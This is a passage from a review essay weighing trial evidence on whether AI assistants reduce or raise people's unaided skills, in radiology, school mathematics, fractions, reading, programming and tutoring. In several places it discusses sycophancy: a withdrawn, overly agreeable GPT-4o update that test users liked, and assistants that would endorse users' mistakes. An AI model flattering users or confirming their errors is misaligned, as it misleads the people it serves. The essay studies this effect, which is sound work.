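|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study that did make this comparison, in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

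A doctor who accepts an AI's advice may still be checking the evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reconsidered their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some who changed a rating said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, while others trusted it more than their own first judgement. Trust was the main reason when residents changed only their confidence, which seems more like reassurance than a second look at the image.

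### When it makes sense not to check

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people used the assistant the same way whatever its error rate, it would raise their overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Fernandes and colleagues found that ChatGPT alone scored slightly higher on the law-test problems than people working with it, so the average participant would have done a little better by copying every answer.

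Checking an answer is worthwhile when *e* × *c* × *L* is greater than *t*, where *e* is how often the assistant is wrong, *c* is the chance that checking will catch and fix an error, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *t* is the effort of checking, with *L* and *t* both measured in minutes here. If a check takes five minutes and fixes half of all errors, it is worthwhile when an uncaught error would waste more than 20 minutes, assuming the assistant is wrong half the time. That threshold rises to 500 minutes if the assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

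Checking is unusually worthwhile in experiments with many planted errors, but participants don't know this at the start. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, for example, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. This doesn't excuse every failure to check, though. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when they had been warned that the system was unreliable.

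The calculation also leaves out any value that checking has as practice. If working through answers helps maintain a skill, people could save time on every task and still be worse off after several years. An error made with the assistant doesn't show that someone has lost the skill. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion today might read the same image correctly tomorrow without the suggestion.

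Shaw and Nave's later experiments give slight evidence about whether using the assistant affects unaided skill, because each participant did one problem without it at a random point among the others. People with no deadline or pay got that problem right 46.9 per cent of the time in the second experiment and 42.4 per cent in the third, compared with 45.8 per cent for people in the first experiment who never had the assistant. A few minutes of access to the assistant did no obvious damage, but one problem per person is a very weak test, and the samples differed.

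None of these experiments varied how agreeable the assistant was, and a sycophantic one would probably cause different errors. Shaw and Nave's faulty assistant would say the ball costs 10 cents even to someone who had correctly worked out that it costs 5. A sycophantic assistant would agree with that person, but it would also confirm the mistake of someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents.

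## Trials that test people after the assistant is taken away

People who practise with an AI assistant often do worse after it is taken away than people who practised without one. Researchers have found this in school mathematics, fractions, reading and programming. These results are the most direct evidence for step 4, the claim that unaided performance falls. Much of the gap probably exists because the people who practised without AI learned more, so the trials are better evidence of missed learning than of skill loss. None of the trials varied how sycophantic the assistant was.

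### What a lower score can mean

In most of these trials, the comparison group spent the session practising. Suppose two groups of students can each solve 60 per cent of a set of fraction problems. One group works through a dozen more problems alone and rises to 70 per cent, while the other copies a dozen answers from an assistant and stays at 60. The second group finishes 10 points behind, even though its skills have not declined.

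The final scores would show the same gap if the first group had stayed at 60 and the second had fallen to 50. Telling the two cases apart requires a pretest about as hard as the final test, and few of the trials have one.

Missed learning is a harm, and for a pupil who needs fractions to progress in mathematics, it may be worse than losing a skill already learned. But it is weak evidence about whether an accountant who learned fractions thirty years ago loses the skill by letting an assistant do them.

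### Mathematics lessons in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest classroom trial. In the autumn term of 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions with each of about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, nearly 1,000 pupils in all. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised it and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

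Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a guided chatbot, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer to each problem and the teachers' list of common student mistakes.

| Average score out of 100 | Books and notes only | Plain chatbot | Guided chatbot |
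|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the chatbot if there was one | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without it | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Each chatbot column shows the average score without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the plain chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the guided one. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the comparison group, while those who had used the guided one did not score detectably lower.

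The 17 per cent loss is relative and amounts to 5.4 points out of 100. It also depends on adjustments for pupils' earlier grades, their teachers and other differences. A simpler comparison without those adjustments, which the researchers had registered in advance, showed a loss of 3.5 points. The direction of the result is fairly secure. The researchers assigned whole classes to each version, but the school fills its ordinary classes at random, and the main analysis leaves out the honours classes, which the school does not fill at random.

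Pupils took no test on the topic before they practised, so the trial cannot show a decline. They had met the material in earlier lessons, but half an hour with a chatbot seems unlikely to have made them forget it. The pupils who used the chatbot probably learned less from asking for answers than their classmates learned from struggling with the textbook.

After each exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had done worse than classmates who had no AI. They rated their performance and learning as highly as those classmates rated their own. Pupils who had used the guided chatbot thought they had done better on the exam than the classmates without AI, but they hadn't. Because both groups overrated themselves compared with those classmates, this is better evidence that AI harms people's ability to judge their own performance than the law-test experiment, where people were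 equally overconfident with and without ChatGPT.

### Wrong answers or too little practice

The plain chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Pupils might therefore have done badly on the exam because they had picked up its mistakes. That would be the error route to harm, although the chatbot made these mistakes on its own rather than by agreeing with the pupil.

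Bastani and colleagues think lack of practice was the main cause. When the chatbot tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, pupils scored lower on that problem, but there was no detectable effect on the matching exam problem. The chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, though high-school pupils should find slips easier to spot. Both results suggest that pupils were copying without reading closely. Their messages also suggest this, since the most common openings were a request for the answer and a pasted copy of the question.

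This evidence isn't decisive. For exam problems whose practice version the chatbot always got right, the same analysis estimates a loss of 3.5 points. That is about two-thirds of the total loss, but it isn't significantly different from zero. There is also weak evidence that arithmetic errors carried over to the exam. Lack of practice is still the better explanation, but the chatbot's errors may have contributed.

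The guided chatbot both had the correct solutions and withheld them, so comparing it with the plain one can't separate the effects of these two differences. A current model would rarely get these problems wrong, so it is now more useful to ask what happens when an assistant gives people correct answers.

### Fractions with correct answers on request

Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The assistant was GPT-5, which had each problem's solution in advance in the fraction experiments. Participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

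| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment found the largest gap in problems solved, but it has a serious flaw. To make sure that everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, a check that people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. They also dropped anyone who failed an attention check. In total, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. So the comparison group lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

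These exclusions could account for the whole difference. If everyone the researchers excluded had failed all three test problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 per cent. This is an extreme assumption, but someone who solved two or fewer of the 12 practice problems probably wouldn't have solved many of the test problems either.

Liu and colleagues point out this flaw and designed the second experiment to remove it. Participants did three easy fraction problems before the assistant appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They dropped about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the other. The gap then shrank from 17 points to 6. The standardised effect, which is the gap divided by the spread of individual scores, went from −0.45 to −0.20. On average, people who'd had the assistant solved about one-fifth of a problem fewer, out of three. The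 difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the better of the two fraction experiments gives little support to the claim about persistence, at least for the group as a whole.

The remaining 6 points may not all be due to the assistant. The comparison group's instructions encouraged them to use pen and paper and take their time, but the AI group's did not. Anyone who already had written working in front of them would have had an advantage on the last three problems. One of those problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice, which favours people who worked it out then.

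This experiment does include a pretest, but the final problems were harder. Each pretest problem took a single step, such as 3/5 + 1/4, while two of the three final problems combined several. The comparison group solved about the same share of both sets, so its members had probably improved. People who used the assistant mainly for answers solved a share of the final set that was 11 percentage points lower than their share of the pretest. They may have lost skill, or they may have done worse because the problems were harder and they hadn't practised.

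### Reading without the assistant

The third experiment used practice questions for the reading section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about bus lanes or library fines, and chose how one writer would reply to the other. They answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three alone. On those three, the AI group scored 13 points lower. The gap was still 11 points after the researchers removed the AI group's two lowest scorers to make the groups the same size.

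Missed learning is a less convincing explanation here. Five questions are very little practice for adults who have been reading for decades, and are unlikely to raise anyone's comprehension by 13 points. Reduced effort seems more plausible, because people who had used the assistant skipped questions more often. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. If people had stopped trying, they might have done well the next morning, or for a better reward.

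It is also possible that the comparison group simply learned how to answer the questions from a panel of reading tips shown during practice. The tips included advice to watch for options that are mostly right but contain one wrong detail. The AI group never saw the panel, which the researchers added so that both groups would lose something from the screen before the test.

### The people who asked for answers

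After the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Problems solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |

The comparison group solved 77 per cent. Asking for answers may do the damage while asking for hints is safe, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results may also reflect differences between the people who made each choice. Those who ignored the assistant practised without AI, as the comparison group did, yet scored 12 points higher. The assistant's help can't have caused that gap. Some of it may be chance, since there were only 37 of them, but people who turn down offered answers are probably keener or better at fractions than average.

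The same selection could work in reverse for those who took the answers. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a poor measure of patience. They say their findings on usage are not necessarily causal. Establishing causation would require random assignment, for instance giving some people an assistant that offers hints and others one that offers solutions.

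### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python weekly for at least a year, but none knew Trio, a library for writing programs that run several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to build two features with it. About half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code at any point. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

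Engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who had coded by hand. Anthropic, which published an account of the trial, calls this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter in relative terms. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it.

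The gap was widest on debugging, the ability to find out why code fails. Those who coded by hand ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin suspect taught them to debug. If so, people who used the assistant learned less because they had fewer errors to learn from. Missing out on this skill matters because engineers need it when an assistant's code goes wrong.

Nobody in the trial knew Trio at the start, so the gap in quiz scores reflects missed learning. The quiz didn't test whether the engineers had become worse at the Python they already knew. The instructions may also have widened the gap. Shen and Tamkin told participants that a quiz would follow but urged them to work as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to delegate that people in many workplaces also have.

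The researchers used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of use. Four people who delegated all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the engineers without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are far too small to rank the patterns, and the engineers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The results do show that some people used an answer-giving assistant and still learned the library.

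*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about coding agents, which carry out longer pieces of work: they raise productivity but harm understanding.

### Better essays and no more knowledge

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) describes a trial in which 117 students wrote an essay, some with help from ChatGPT and others with help from a human expert or a checklist. According to Fan, who reviews this trial alongside the others, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to how much students learned about the topic or how well they applied it elsewhere.

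The students with ChatGPT did spend less of the session evaluating their work and orienting themselves to the task, which the researchers call metacognitive laziness. Step 3 of the five steps therefore occurred, but the trial did not detect step 4. With 117 people divided among several kinds of help, it could easily have missed a modest loss.

Reviewers sometimes overstate the harm the trial found. Fan reports no detectable difference in motivation, but *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a trial of essay writing and metacognitive laziness, apparently this one, for the claim that such offloading can stunt students' intrinsic motivation.

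### Smaller gains on a logic puzzle

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. Its 124 participants used five logical rules to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated assistant, not a chatbot. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and slightly reduced the participant's score. The reduction was nearly twice as large for one group as for another, and a third group had no help.

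Every group got better. Wu and colleagues measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute:

| Group | Improvement from first to last unaided phase | Time per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No help | +1.95 objects per minute | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | +1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | +1.32 | 112 seconds |

So help did not make the average person worse at the puzzle. At most, it slowed their improvement, and even that is uncertain because the difference between cheap help and no help falls well short of the usual standard for statistical significance. All three groups were equally accurate at the end. People who'd had cheap help were significantly slower than the others, but those who'd had expensive help were as quick as those who'd had none.

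Part of the problem is that 33 of the 82 people with access to the assistant never used it. Price also had only a weak effect on the number of requests, so the groups differed less in their use of the assistant than the researchers intended.

Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working before they first asked for help made slightly larger gains. The number of requests made no difference after allowing for people's initial ability. An extra minute of solo work during the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy later and 2.5 per cent faster answers. This may be because effort builds skill, which would make "try it yourself first" good advice, or because people who are getting the hang of a puzzle naturally work at it longer before asking. The researchers describe the link as an association, and the estimate only just excludes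 zero.

### Telling real news from fake

None of these tasks involves much judgement in the everyday sense. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing it. The study followed 67 people for a month as they tried to tell real news items from fabricated ones, each with a headline and an image. GPT-4o used evidence from a web search to argue with people when they misjudged an item and supported them when they were right, which is the opposite of flattery.

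Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with the AI and judged them again, and then judged four new items alone. In the short term, the conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by 21 points on average. People who began with the wrong answer changed it 81 per cent of the time.

Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the decline came from people failing to recognise the fakes. Because the trial compared the same people over time, this decline looks like the skill loss that other trials couldn't show.

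There are two good reasons for caution. First, each session also began with an unaided test, and a lasting loss of skill should have appeared there too. Scores on that test fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a small gain. Second, people may have been tired. This is plausible at the end of a 40-minute session with as many as nine rounds of argument about each of four items. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions and that the larger drop reflects some mixture of dependence and tiredness.

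The study also had no comparison group that judged the news without AI. That group's scores might have fallen too, out of boredom or because the later fakes happened to be harder. Each test had only four items, so the 15-point fall means about 0.6 fewer correct answers per person on average.

The finding that people did not improve is more secure. After two sessions with an assistant that corrected their errors and explained why, they were no better at spotting fakes on their own. This counts against the view that correction alone protects users' skills. Most of the assistant's explanations concerned the particular item being judged. For example, learning from a web search that one protest never took place does little to help someone judge the next photograph.

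Rani and colleagues looked for styles of conversation that might teach more. People whose conversations included guiding questions tended to be better at detecting fakes at the start of sessions, and people whose AI gave the answer away immediately tended to be worse. The study compared 21 styles and did not randomly assign people to them, so these patterns are only hypotheses to test. People who already reasoned well may have prompted the chatbot to ask more questions.

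### How long the effects last

Most of these trials measured what people could do within minutes of losing the assistant.

| Trial | Time with the assistant | Last unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice periods in four sessions over a term | Later in the same session |
| Liu and colleagues | Most of a 13- to 15-minute study | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Minutes later |
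| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | After a short break |
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions over four weeks | Later in the same session |
| Barcaui | A period of study | After 45 days |

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional means. According to Fan, the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory*, describes the findings as a trade-off in which the tool can speed up learning at first but may weaken retention.

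This is the best evidence that the disadvantage of studying with an assistant can outlast the session. Neither tiredness nor an interrupted way of working can explain a gap six weeks later. But the test measured how much of the material students remembered, and people can forget the content of a course and still reason as well as before. The gap also again reflects missed learning rather than the loss of a skill students already had, since the ChatGPT group was behind on material that both groups had set out to learn.

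Step 5 claims that the decline both lasts and accumulates. Barcaui's trial can only address whether it lasts, because it followed the effects of a single period of study. Bastani and colleagues ran four sessions, which could show a widening gap, but their main analysis pools them. Rani and colleagues found a steady fall across three sessions, but only in the scores most likely to be affected by tiredness, and they had no comparison group.

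### Helpful assistants, not sycophantic ones

Some of the assistants in these trials pleased users by doing the work for them and others refused to, but none was designed to endorse a mistake. Liu's assistant supplied correct solutions on request, Wu's was always right, and Rani's argued with people who were wrong. The plain chatbot in Turkey came closest to sycophancy. It was instructed to tutor the pupil but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully", and when pupils told it to give the answer, it usually did.

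The guided chatbot was instructed to be encouraging and to tell pupils they were capable of solving the problem. This made it the warmer of the two by design and, unlike the other, it did no detectable harm to exam scores. But the pupils who used it wrongly believed they had done better on the exam, and its warmth may have contributed to that belief. The two chatbots differed in too many ways to attribute the belief to the encouragement, and pupils who had just scored 65 on the practice had another reason to feel confident.

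The breakdown of pupils' messages in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the trial's working paper, suggests that sycophancy would matter most in a guided tutor. Pupils with the plain chatbot seldom opened by proposing their own answer, so it had few mistakes to agree with. With the guided chatbot, attempted answers had become the most common opening by the fourth session, at 24 per cent. Getting pupils to try first is probably what protected their learning, but it also means that they state their mistakes, and a guided tutor that accepted those mistakes could do harm that a tutor that just gives answers would not.

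## Trials in which AI tutoring and guided help raised learning

In other trials, by contrast, people who had used AI later did better on their own than people who hadn't used it. The gains appeared in tests on new topics, university exams, school mathematics and conversations with someone in distress. Using AI therefore doesn't always lower unaided performance. These trials are less reassuring about everyday use, because most tested assistants designed to teach, and one of the largest compared its tutors with no teaching at all.

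### An ordinary chatbot and an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use AI and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open. The rest had ordinary resources such as Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then took a test without help, and came back about a week later for another test and essay.

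| Measured without AI | Students who had no AI | Difference for students who had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | +7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points (0.21) |
| Essay a week later, out of 10 | 4.5 | +0.3 (0.24) |

The tests had five and ten questions, so each gain comes to about four-tenths of a question. Only the immediate gain is statistically significant by the usual standard, and cheating may account for part of it. Students who'd had AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations when those who admitted it are excluded. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the delayed gains are more trustworthy in that respect, though less certain statistically.

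The students with AI didn't think they knew more than the others did, unlike the Turkish pupils with the guided chatbot, who wrongly believed they had done better.

Contractor and Reyes also had someone read the chat logs and sort the AI users by how they had used it. About 61 per cent only worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, 9 per cent only had it do the work, and 27 per cent did both. On a test a week later, the people who had worked with it scored 0.24 standard deviations above the comparison group, and those who had delegated scored 0.24 below. Neither difference is statistically significant, and only about six people delegated, though the contrast fits the practice route to harm. The delegators also chose to delegate, so they may have been less interested in the topic.

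Students in the experiment had a fixed amount of time, and most used all of it. In ordinary coursework, many people use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

### A term with tools the lecturers designed

The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), lasted much longer, following 7,200 students over three terms in subjects such as statistics, optimisation and decision analysis. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own classes, with technical help from the researchers. Many built tutors that asked questions or supplied practice problems, and some had students interview simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, then compared the two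 groups on how much their exam scores had changed from earlier years. Students were not allowed to use AI in the exams, most of which were on paper and supervised.

Students who had used the tools in real courses scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams in mathematics and decision-making, enough to lift an average student above about 63 per cent of the comparison students. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59, because the estimate rests on only 44 term-long classes. Even so, this is probably the strongest evidence against a general version of the skill-atrophy argument. One of the researchers was Hamsa Bastani, the first author of the Turkish trial that found harm.

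The gain may not be due to the AI alone, since a lecturer who has spent weeks designing a tutor may also teach more attentively that term. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial compares courses with and without purpose-built tools. It doesn't show how either group would have done with no AI.

Students did not rate the improved courses any higher in their end-of-term evaluations, so a university that judged the tools by those ratings would have missed the benefit. User approval was an equally poor guide for OpenAI, whose test users liked the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

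### AI tutors and human tutors

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutoring with questions modelled on the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The 2,383 participants first took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE, before taking a matching test alone.

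People with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. Human tutors did almost exactly as well as the AI ones. Northcutt and colleagues established that the two kinds of tutor were equivalent for mathematics and for mathematics and verbal reasoning combined, but did not establish this for verbal reasoning alone.

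The researchers also dropped 186 AI sessions in which the student had barely taken part, about 8 per cent of those that otherwise qualified. This probably overstates the AI tutors' benefit a little, but it can't explain the result, because the excluded students would have had to do about 77 points worse than the rest to cancel the gain.

A bigger problem is that nobody spent the hour doing GRE questions alone. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that practice without a tutor might have produced much of the same gain.

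*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with a more demanding comparison. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools, who used Eedi's mathematics platform. When pupils in the comparison group got the first question of a unit wrong, they saw a written hint about that mistake. The other pupils had a text chat instead, either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The platform chose the tutor at random for each chat. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it, and approved 76.4 per cent with no more than one or two characters changed.

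| Help after a mistake | Then answered the same question correctly | Answered the first question of the next unit correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The next unit covered a new topic that built on the last, so that column is the better measure of learning. LearnLM's 10-point lead over written hints is well supported, but its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain because the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

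Leaving the reasoning to pupils can frustrate them. About 44 per cent of the supervisors' edits adjusted the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions until some pupils became exasperated. Without a supervisor, more of those pupils might have given up, so the results don't show how well LearnLM would do alone. They also don't show the effect of several months with only the AI, because the same pupils alternated between human tutors and LearnLM.

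### Practice for difficult conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested a skill closer to everyday judgement. Each of 968 American adults had three short text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Between conversations, some participants received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos of a human expert, some did both, and the rest did neither. All participants wrote their own replies.

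People who had the AI coach improved by 0.98 standard deviations more than people who had no feedback. The gain was 0.55 for those who watched the videos and 1.26 for those who had both. The coach's effect is one of the largest in this research, but the videos had more than half that effect and lasted only 92 seconds in total.

GPT-4o both coached participants and scored them on the same six behaviours, such as validating feelings and not giving unrequested advice, so participants may partly have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. Human raters did tend to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a rater would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve implies about 58 per cent for an average-sized improvement.

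The whole experiment took about 20 minutes, so the improvement may not have lasted. Still, AI feedback made people better at handling one uncomfortable situation, whereas Myra Cheng worried that AI advice would leave people less able to handle such situations.

### What the averages show

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials that tested people without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29). Fan reports a larger estimate for mathematics education, 0.42 (range 0.13 to 0.72), from Strohmaier and colleagues, who also found substantial publication bias. Studies with favourable results seem to have been more likely to be published, so the true average is probably lower.

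Many of the studies are also too small. Liang and colleagues' systematic review of 56 studies, which Fan also describes, found that only 21 per cent met minimum requirements for statistical power. Small studies can easily miss a modest harm or benefit, and they tend to exaggerate the significant effects they do find. Fan also cites reviews in which only a small minority of studies provided strong evidence of cause and effect. According to those reviews, the research shows a short-term boost, but it is not certain that the boost carries over to new situations.

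Particular assistants could harm learning even if the average effect is positive, because the average combines tutors that withhold answers with chatbots that supply them. It also covers only the assistants researchers chose to test. If most people outside trials mainly ask for finished answers, the average effect in everyday use could be lower, or even negative.

### What the comparison group did

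Whether AI seems to help also depends on what the comparison group did. If practising alone raises students' scores from 60 to 70 per cent and an AI tutor raises them to 66, the tutor will look 4 points worse than practice but 6 points better than an hour of unrelated videos that leaves scores unchanged.

| Trial | What the comparison group did | Last unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Studied the same topic with ordinary resources | A week later |
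| Li and colleagues | Took similar courses without the new tools | Course exams |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Watched unrelated videos | Straight after the hour |
| The LearnLM Team | Read written hints | At the start of the next unit |
| Kumar and colleagues | Practised without feedback | Later in the same session |

This only partly explains the conflict with the trials that found losses, where the comparison group usually practised. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the comparison group also read and wrote about the topic, and the students with AI still did better.

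The type of task may explain more. Someone who knows almost nothing about carbon capture has little skill to practise and can learn a lot from a clear explanation. The Turkish pupils were learning to carry out procedures their teacher had just explained, so reading a finished solution replaced the practice they needed. This fits the idea that ready-made answers do less harm to beginners, although none of these trials tested it directly.

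The timing of the test probably matters too. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the gain in percentage points was about half as large after a week, though chance could explain the drop. Barcaui's students, who had also studied new material with ChatGPT, were 11 points behind after 45 days. A later test at Middlebury might have found no advantage. The university exams give more reason to think that gains last, because some of the material would have been weeks old, but students could revise with the new tools right up to the exam.

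These trials are about acquiring knowledge and skill, so they provide little evidence on whether experts lose what they already have. However, Contractor and Reyes cite research by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This result is evidence against the idea that experts' skills always fade when AI does part of their work, though it can't show what would happen over years of use.

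### Who does the reasoning

The most popular explanation for the mixed results is that people learn only when they do the reasoning themselves instead of leaving it to the assistant. The best test is to give everyone the same AI tool and randomly vary how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments of this kind. Researchers told the AI to withhold answers, for example, or required learners to take notes. In four of the six, including the Turkish trial, learners who were steered towards doing more of the work scored higher on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In another, students learned no more from a structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

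The explanation is right more often than not, but making people think harder doesn't always help. In the semester-long trial reported in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025), 329 students revised their work more often after explicit feedback than after prompts to reflect. According to Fan, a blend of the two produced the highest revision rate, 27.5 per cent, against 12.1 per cent, apparently for the reflective prompts alone. But more revision doesn't necessarily mean more learning. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) covers 13,037 students, but it too looks at engagement, confidence and the quality of submitted work rather than learning itself.

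*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025) found no significant difference in exam results between types of AI feedback across three midterms. Students said they paid most attention to feedback when they had been sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. If these reports are accurate, asking students to state their confidence before they see the feedback might improve their calibration, even if it doesn't raise their marks.

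The large AI companies have built the same principle into study modes, which are meant to guide students through a problem instead of solving it for them. Fan found no evaluation published up to mid-2026 of what students learn from these modes. The trials of tutors are only indirect evidence for study modes, partly because a student who gets tired of hints can open an ordinary chat. It can also be hard to stop a model from answering. One lecturer in the trial by Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, and the tool still "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

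### Whether these tutors agreed less

None of these trials measured or varied how often the AI endorsed a student's mistake, so they can't show whether the successful tutors worked partly because they were less sycophantic.

The instructions for LearnLM suggest that a tutor can be both warm and firm. The model was to be friendly, address the pupil's misconception and not give away the answer, and the sample replies in the instructions are full of praise such as "Fantastic work". The instructions also included the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's error, which made it easier for the model not to go along with the error. When the supervising tutors later reviewed the drafts they had changed, they found only five factual errors, out of 3,617 messages in all. Telling a pupil that a wrong answer was right should have counted as a factual error, so the model probably rarely agreed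 outright with mistakes. But the tutors didn't review the messages they had approved unchanged, and they weren't checking for replies that merely blurred a mistake.

After their conversations, 87 per cent of participants said they had shown clear understanding of the other person's feelings, but the AI judge rated only 9 per cent as having done so effectively. An AI coach that accepted these self-assessments would have had little to teach. Kumar and colleagues found that 28.9 per cent of the coach's sentences contained something other than specific advice, such as praise or a general evaluation, but they didn't check whether the praise was deserved.

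The Middlebury students, by contrast, used ordinary GPT-4o, with no changes to make it less agreeable, in the same spring that OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update. They still learned more with GPT-4o. Most of them were asking about a subject they barely knew, so they probably had few firm mistaken beliefs for it to reinforce.

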